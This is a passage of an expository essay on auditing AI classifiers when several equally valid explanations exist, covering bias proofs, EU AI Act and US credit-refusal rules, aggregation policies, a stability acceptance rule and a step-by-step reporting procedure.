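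Longer explanations can reduce trust as well. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that act on stated beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. Shorter ones, which covered only why the agent chose one action over another, led to more trust than full ones. The paper suggests that length or complexity may be the reason. The agent was trustworthy, so lower trust was a mistake, whereas some distrust was necessary in Palod and colleagues' experiment because half of the answers were wrong.

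People will also read only so much. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in an online study spent little time on even one explanation. Trust may make this worse. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." These are correlations, but they suggest that a display designed to increase trust could discourage the checking an audit depends on.

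### Audit findings

There is some evidence that a well-designed display of several explanations helps people predict a model's behavior, but the evidence about trust is mixed. None of these experiments measured whether several explanations lead to more correct audit findings. Palod and colleagues came closest, because their participants had to detect errors, but detecting a wrong exam answer is a different task from finding a fault in a model.

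Better predictions do not guarantee better findings either. The students in Shitole and colleagues' study could predict which covered image would keep its label without having to decide whether the classifier was using an acceptable part of the image.

Researchers could test this directly with the biased college-admission classifier. They could show some reviewers only {grades, exam} as an explanation of Lisa's admission and show others {grades, hometown} as well, then ask both groups whether the classifier is biased (it is) and whether the decision about Lisa was biased (it was not). Reviewers who see only {grades, exam} have no evidence of the classifier's bias. Those who see both explanations have enough evidence to recognize it, but some might wrongly conclude that Lisa got in because of her hometown. The test would also need unbiased classifiers, since reviewers who see more explanations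 have more chances to find something that looks suspicious.

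## How an auditor can treat competing explanations

An auditor who finds several equally good explanations does not always have to choose between them. By Darwiche and Hirth's theorem, a classifier is biased if even one minimal sufficient explanation includes a protected feature. So {grades, hometown} shows that the college-admission classifier is biased, even if 99 of 100 searches return {grades, exam} instead.

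Showing that a classifier is unbiased is much harder than showing that it is biased, because the auditor has to rule out, for every possible applicant, any explanation that shows bias. Any claim that excludes alternatives has the same problem, even a claim about one decision. People will take "She got in because of her exam result" to mean that she wouldn't have got in without that result, and a search that returns one explanation can't establish that.

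### What the law requires

The EU AI Act addresses explanations in three main places. One is Annex IV, which covers the technical file that the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) must prepare. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the file must describe the system's general logic, its key design choices, what it is designed to optimize for and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess the technical measures that help users interpret the outputs, and include signed and dated test reports. A circuit or a list of important features could be included in the file, but the annex requires neither.

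Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for deployers (the organizations that use the system) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable feature rankings are among the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). They describe this clause as covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it covers circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The next clause covers those risks and fits their argument better. For example, a deployer who relies on an unstable ranking to check for discrimination could miss it.

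*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply to critical infrastructure systems, where other laws restrict it, or where EU law already provides it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

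The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, left the wording of all three provisions unchanged. But it postponed the duties in Annex IV and Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. It also lets smaller companies fill in a simplified form for Annex IV. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it's unclear how much use this right will be to anyone until December 2027.

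In the United States, lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the relevant rule, Regulation B. The reasons must be specific, and telling applicants that their credit score was too low is not enough. But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interprets the rule as requiring lenders to disclose the principal reasons. It sets no fixed number but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

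The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not tick a reason on a sample form unless it accurately reflects why they refused. The agency withdrew both guidance documents in May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The withdrawal did not change Regulation B.

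None of these rules plainly requires a unique explanation, and none provides a way to choose between two explanations that are both true. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income and high debts, and also anyone with a short work history and a recent default. An applicant with all four problems gives the lender two sufficient reasons to refuse. The lender could list all four factors and stay within the number the CFPB considers helpful, but the applicant could not tell from the list which combination of changes would lead to approval. If they raised their income and paid off their debts, the lender would still refuse them because of their work history and default. If they paid off their debts and proved that the default was a recording error, the lender would accept them.

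### Policies for competing explanations

The lender's rule has the same structure as the four-feature model, which outputs yes if a and b are both present or if c and d are both present. The table shows what different policies return for that model when all four features are present.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Reject unstable claims | Nothing if the search alternates between the pairs; {a,b} if it breaks ties alphabetically |
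| Report the whole set | {a,b} or {c,d} |
| Report only what all explanations share (the intersection) | No features |
| Report every feature that appears in any explanation (the union) | a, b, c and d |
| Vote on features | Half the votes for each feature, so no majority |
| Average | A weight of 0.5 for each feature |
| Choose by further tests | Both pairs pass |
| Accept whatever predicts and controls the model | Depends on the standard |

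An auditor might reject unstable claims because an audit is of little use if a second auditor can't reproduce it. This policy also means the auditor doesn't have to decide which explanation is right. But it treats a model with two real reasons for a decision as if the evidence were poor, and it accepts an arbitrary choice of explanation as long as the search always makes the same one. It can also reject a correct finding. If only 8 of 100 searches return {grades, hometown}, the auditor would reject that explanation as unstable, even though comparing the model's decisions on two applicants who differ only in hometown is enough to confirm the bias.

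Reporting the whole set of explanations avoids these problems. The accurate answer for the refused applicant is that either of two combinations was enough for the refusal, which also shows what they would have to change. The full list can be very long, since a model with 20 pairs of features can have 1,048,576 minimal sufficient explanations. Sometimes one sentence can replace the list, such as "the output stays yes as long as at least one feature of each pair remains." Completeness is a harder problem than length, because a search can rarely show that it has found every explanation.

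The intersection of all minimal sufficient explanations is short, and each feature in it is necessary for the decision. If the features are all yes/no, an auditor can test whether a feature belongs to the intersection by changing that feature alone, without finding any sufficient explanations. The output changes exactly when the feature belongs. An empty intersection means that no single feature was necessary, but it is easy to misread as "no feature mattered." The intersection can also omit evidence an audit needs. For Lisa, the applicant with two sufficient reasons for admission, it includes only her grades and omits her hometown.

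The union would keep Lisa's hometown in the report, but it doesn't show whether features are joined by "and" or "or", as in the lender's list of four factors. If the search has missed some explanations, the union may also be too small and the intersection too large. An auditor should therefore be careful about calling a feature irrelevant because it is not in the union, or necessary because it is in the intersection.

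Voting and averaging give a short result that usually changes little from run to run. They suit questions about a training procedure, because averaging over many models cancels chance differences between them. But for one fixed model, an explanation's vote count reflects how often the search finds it, not any priority within the model.

Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting an uncertainty measure alongside importance scores averaged over several models, such as the standard deviation or how often each feature ranks near the top. They would treat cases with a lot of disagreement as uncertain instead of giving a single unqualified explanation. In the four-feature model, a standard deviation of 0.5 beside each average would reveal the disagreement, but not which features belong together.

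Caraker and colleagues argue that using SHAP to audit a model for proxies of protected features is unreliable when features are correlated, because the result can depend on the training seed. In their example, a lender's model uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, either could come out as the main factor about half the time, so the reason given in a refusal letter would depend on chance. This is a good argument against applying one audit to every future version of a model. It matters less when auditing a model already in use, because that model's seed is fixed and the auditor can change the suspected proxy and observe the output.

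An auditor can choose between competing explanations by running further tests, which bring in evidence that the search did not optimize. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework from Vilas and colleagues, based on lessons from neuroscience, in which an explanation becomes more trustworthy by meeting several different criteria. But an auditor cannot use tests to choose between two explanations that are both true, and size is a poor reason to prefer one. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

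The most permissive policy is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. The best argument for it is that people usually want an explanation for some purpose and can check whether it serves that purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics warned that a method for locating concepts in a network might activate pathways the model does not normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

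That answer may satisfy an engineer who wants to change the model, but an auditor often has to report what the model relied on. Predicting the output correctly is a weak standard for this on its own. The rule "yes exactly when a and b are both present" gives the right output for 13 of the 16 possible inputs, but it fails as a guide to what controls the output, because removing a from the full input does not change the yes.

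These policies suit different questions, so an auditor can use more than one in the same report. To show bias, the auditor needs one verified explanation. To show that a feature was necessary, the auditor needs the single-feature test. A person who wants to contest a decision needs the alternatives with their "and" and "or" intact. An average is appropriate only when the question is about many models, such as those a lender will produce by retraining.

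### Mahale's acceptance rule

Mahale turned the rejection of unstable claims into a numerical rule. The most common statement across all defensible combinations of settings is acceptable for a regulatory file if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerance, the largest share of specifications that may support other statements. Mahale considered tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which require modal shares of at least 95, 90 and 80 percent.

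Suppose 100 runs with different settings produce three statements, with 62 runs for the first, 30 for the second and 8 for the third. The modal share is 0.62. The flip rate is

F = 1 − (62 × 61 + 30 × 29 + 8 × 7) / (100 × 99) = 0.52

so two runs drawn at random lead to different statements slightly more than half the time. At a tolerance of 0.20 the claim needs a modal share of 0.80, so it fails. It would pass only at a tolerance of 0.38 or more.

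Passing also guarantees less agreement than it may seem to. With a modal share of exactly 0.80, two runs drawn at random from the 100 still disagree 32 to 36 percent of the time, depending on how the other 20 runs are divided. For a second auditor to reach the same conclusion at least nine times in ten, the tolerance has to be about 0.05.

Under the rule's reporting protocol, the analyst has to list the settings they considered, with a published source for each, and publish the program that turns results into statements. They also report the modal share, the flip rate and how often each setting failed to produce a result. Mahale points out that the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. That makes the rule practical for an agency without its own interpretability specialists.

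It also leaves room for manipulation, because the modal share depends on the declared range of settings. In the example, suppose all 30 runs that support the second statement use the same metric. If the analyst excludes that metric, the first statement has 62 of 70 runs, or 89 percent, and passes at a tolerance of 0.20. The analyst could instead add 100 runs with minor variations. If they all support the first statement, its share rises to 162 of 200, or 81 percent, which also passes.

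Vague wording has a similar effect. Mahale prepared statements for affected people at three levels of detail. The most common statement had a share of 47.9 percent with eight possible statements, 48.8 percent with four, and 72.9 percent with two. Even the two-statement version failed, but a version with only one possible statement would always pass, so the regulator should set the level of detail before anyone calculates the share.

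Agreement also does not prove that a statement is true. For example, the statements from randomly drawn GPT-2 circuits of 1,000 edges or more have a modal share of 100 percent. The rule can identify claims that depend too heavily on the analyst's choices, but a claim that passes still needs a test against the model.

### Tests that separate the candidates

To test competing explanations, the auditor has to turn each into a prediction. "{a,b} was enough" and "{c,d} was enough" can both be true because they make predictions about different inputs. The first predicts a yes when only a and b are present, and the second predicts a yes when only c and d are present. Running the model on each input confirms both predictions, so the auditor should report both explanations.

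The claims "the model outputs yes only if a and b are present" and "the model outputs yes only if c and d are present" conflict. For an input with just a and b, the first allows a yes and the second rules it out. The model outputs yes, so the second claim is false. It also outputs yes for an input with just c and d, so the first is false. After these two runs, the natural replacement is "the model outputs yes only if a and b are present or c and d are present."

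When the explanations are circuits, the auditor can intervene on the network instead of the input. If one explanation attributes a behaviour to early layers and another to late layers, they should imply different results when the auditor replaces the activity in each set of layers. If they imply the same result for every intervention, they may differ only in description.

These tests require access to the model. The 2026 amendments allow the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises and to explain those systems. It can also appoint independent auditors. It mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. An auditor that a company hires privately has to negotiate this access.

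### When every candidate is wrong

An auditor who tests only inputs where the candidate explanations disagree may not discover that all of them are wrong. Suppose an auditor of the four-feature model has only two candidates, "yes exactly when a and b are present" and "yes exactly when a, b and c are present". They disagree only when a and b are present and c is absent. The model outputs yes for those inputs, so the auditor accepts the first candidate. But both candidates wrongly predict no when c and d are present without both a and b, and the auditor never tests those inputs because the candidates agree on them.

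Testing the rule on random inputs offers some protection. The accepted rule is wrong for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, so ten random ones would have an 87 percent chance of exposing it. Rare exceptions are harder to find this way. If the rule were wrong for one input in a thousand, ten random inputs would have only about a 1 percent chance of exposing it.

*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulated systems that change over time. The program starts with a theory that may lack a mechanism, such as an effect that levels off at high values. It can run up to 32 experiments and add mechanisms from a fixed list. It recovered the true mechanism in 57.75 percent of 400 test systems when it chose the experiments for which its candidate theories' predictions differed most, and in 47 percent when it spread the experiments out evenly. The paper's own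 method pairs each proposed addition with an experiment that tests whether the addition is necessary. It recovered the true mechanism in 89.5 percent of the systems, compared with 79.5 percent for the best of the other methods.

The method rejects the current theory when a ratio becomes large enough:

E = (probability of the results under the alternative predictions) / (highest probability the current theory can give them)

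The program has to fix each alternative prediction before it receives the result. To keep the total risk of rejecting a correct theory at or below 5 percent, it rejects the first theory only if the alternative makes the results at least 40 times as probable as the current theory can. This threshold is higher for later theories. The 5 percent limit holds no matter when the program stops, which would be useful in an audit because auditors rarely know in advance how many tests they will need.

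In the denominator, one version of the theory has to account for all the results together, because a theory with an adjustable number can often fit any single experiment. When Ma and colleagues chose experiments by a score that let the theory readjust for each one, recovery fell from 89.5 to 70.5 percent. Likewise, an auditor should not let a company reinterpret its explanation after each test. If "the model relies on income" becomes "the model relies on income, except for young applicants" after a failed test, the new claim needs fresh tests.

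Ma and colleagues also tried 200 systems whose true mechanism was missing from the list. Their program correctly reported that the list was insufficient for 88 percent of them and accepted a wrong theory for 5.5 percent. These rates probably don't carry over to explanations of AI models, which the study did not cover. The simulated systems had a clear set of possible mechanisms, and nobody has a comparable list for a large neural network. But an auditor with access to a model can usually run far more than 32 experiments. The auditor should also be allowed to conclude that none of the explanations passes.

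### A reporting procedure

A party that is free to choose among equally good explanations may present the one that favours it most. The following procedure makes that harder by fixing the main choices early and requiring a search for other explanations.

1. Fix the objective before running any search. This includes how to fill in missing features, the size limit, the tolerance and the level of detail of the final statement. The auditor should record these choices with a date. Mahale did this and also drafted two abstracts in advance, so that neither outcome could become a surprise in the write-up.

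2. Rerun the search with new seeds, keeping the model and data fixed. With 59 runs, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing any given explanation that the search returns at least 5 percent of the time. Record the scores too, since an explanation with a much worse score is not a real competitor.

3. Resample the data, such as the prompts for a circuit or the background records for SHAP. Report how much the explanations overlap and how often each feature appears. The proposed minimum overlap of 0.8 for circuits is only a suggestion, so the figure itself is more useful than a pass or fail.

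4. Vary the settings, both one at a time and together. Report the settings that produced no explanation, because leaving them out can make the rest look more consistent than they are.

5. Search deliberately for alternatives. Forbid one feature of a known explanation, search again, and repeat with each of the others, so that alternatives that share some of its features can still turn up.

6. Group the explanations by function. Two that make the same predictions for every available test belong together, even if they name different components. Otherwise a hundred near-copies of one explanation could outvote a single real alternative.

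7. Test the groups on new inputs. Include inputs where they disagree, inputs where they all agree, and some random ones. To check whether a feature was necessary, change that feature alone.

8. State what survives, for which version of the model and under which objective. List the explanations that failed and the possibilities that nobody tested.

For Lisa, the auditor's report might read: "Good grades and a passed exam were enough for admission, and so were good grades and a rich hometown. Changing only Lisa's hometown would not have changed her decision. Changing only Heather's hometown would have changed the decision about Heather, who failed the exam, so the classifier is biased. We did not check whether Lisa's admission had other sufficient reasons."
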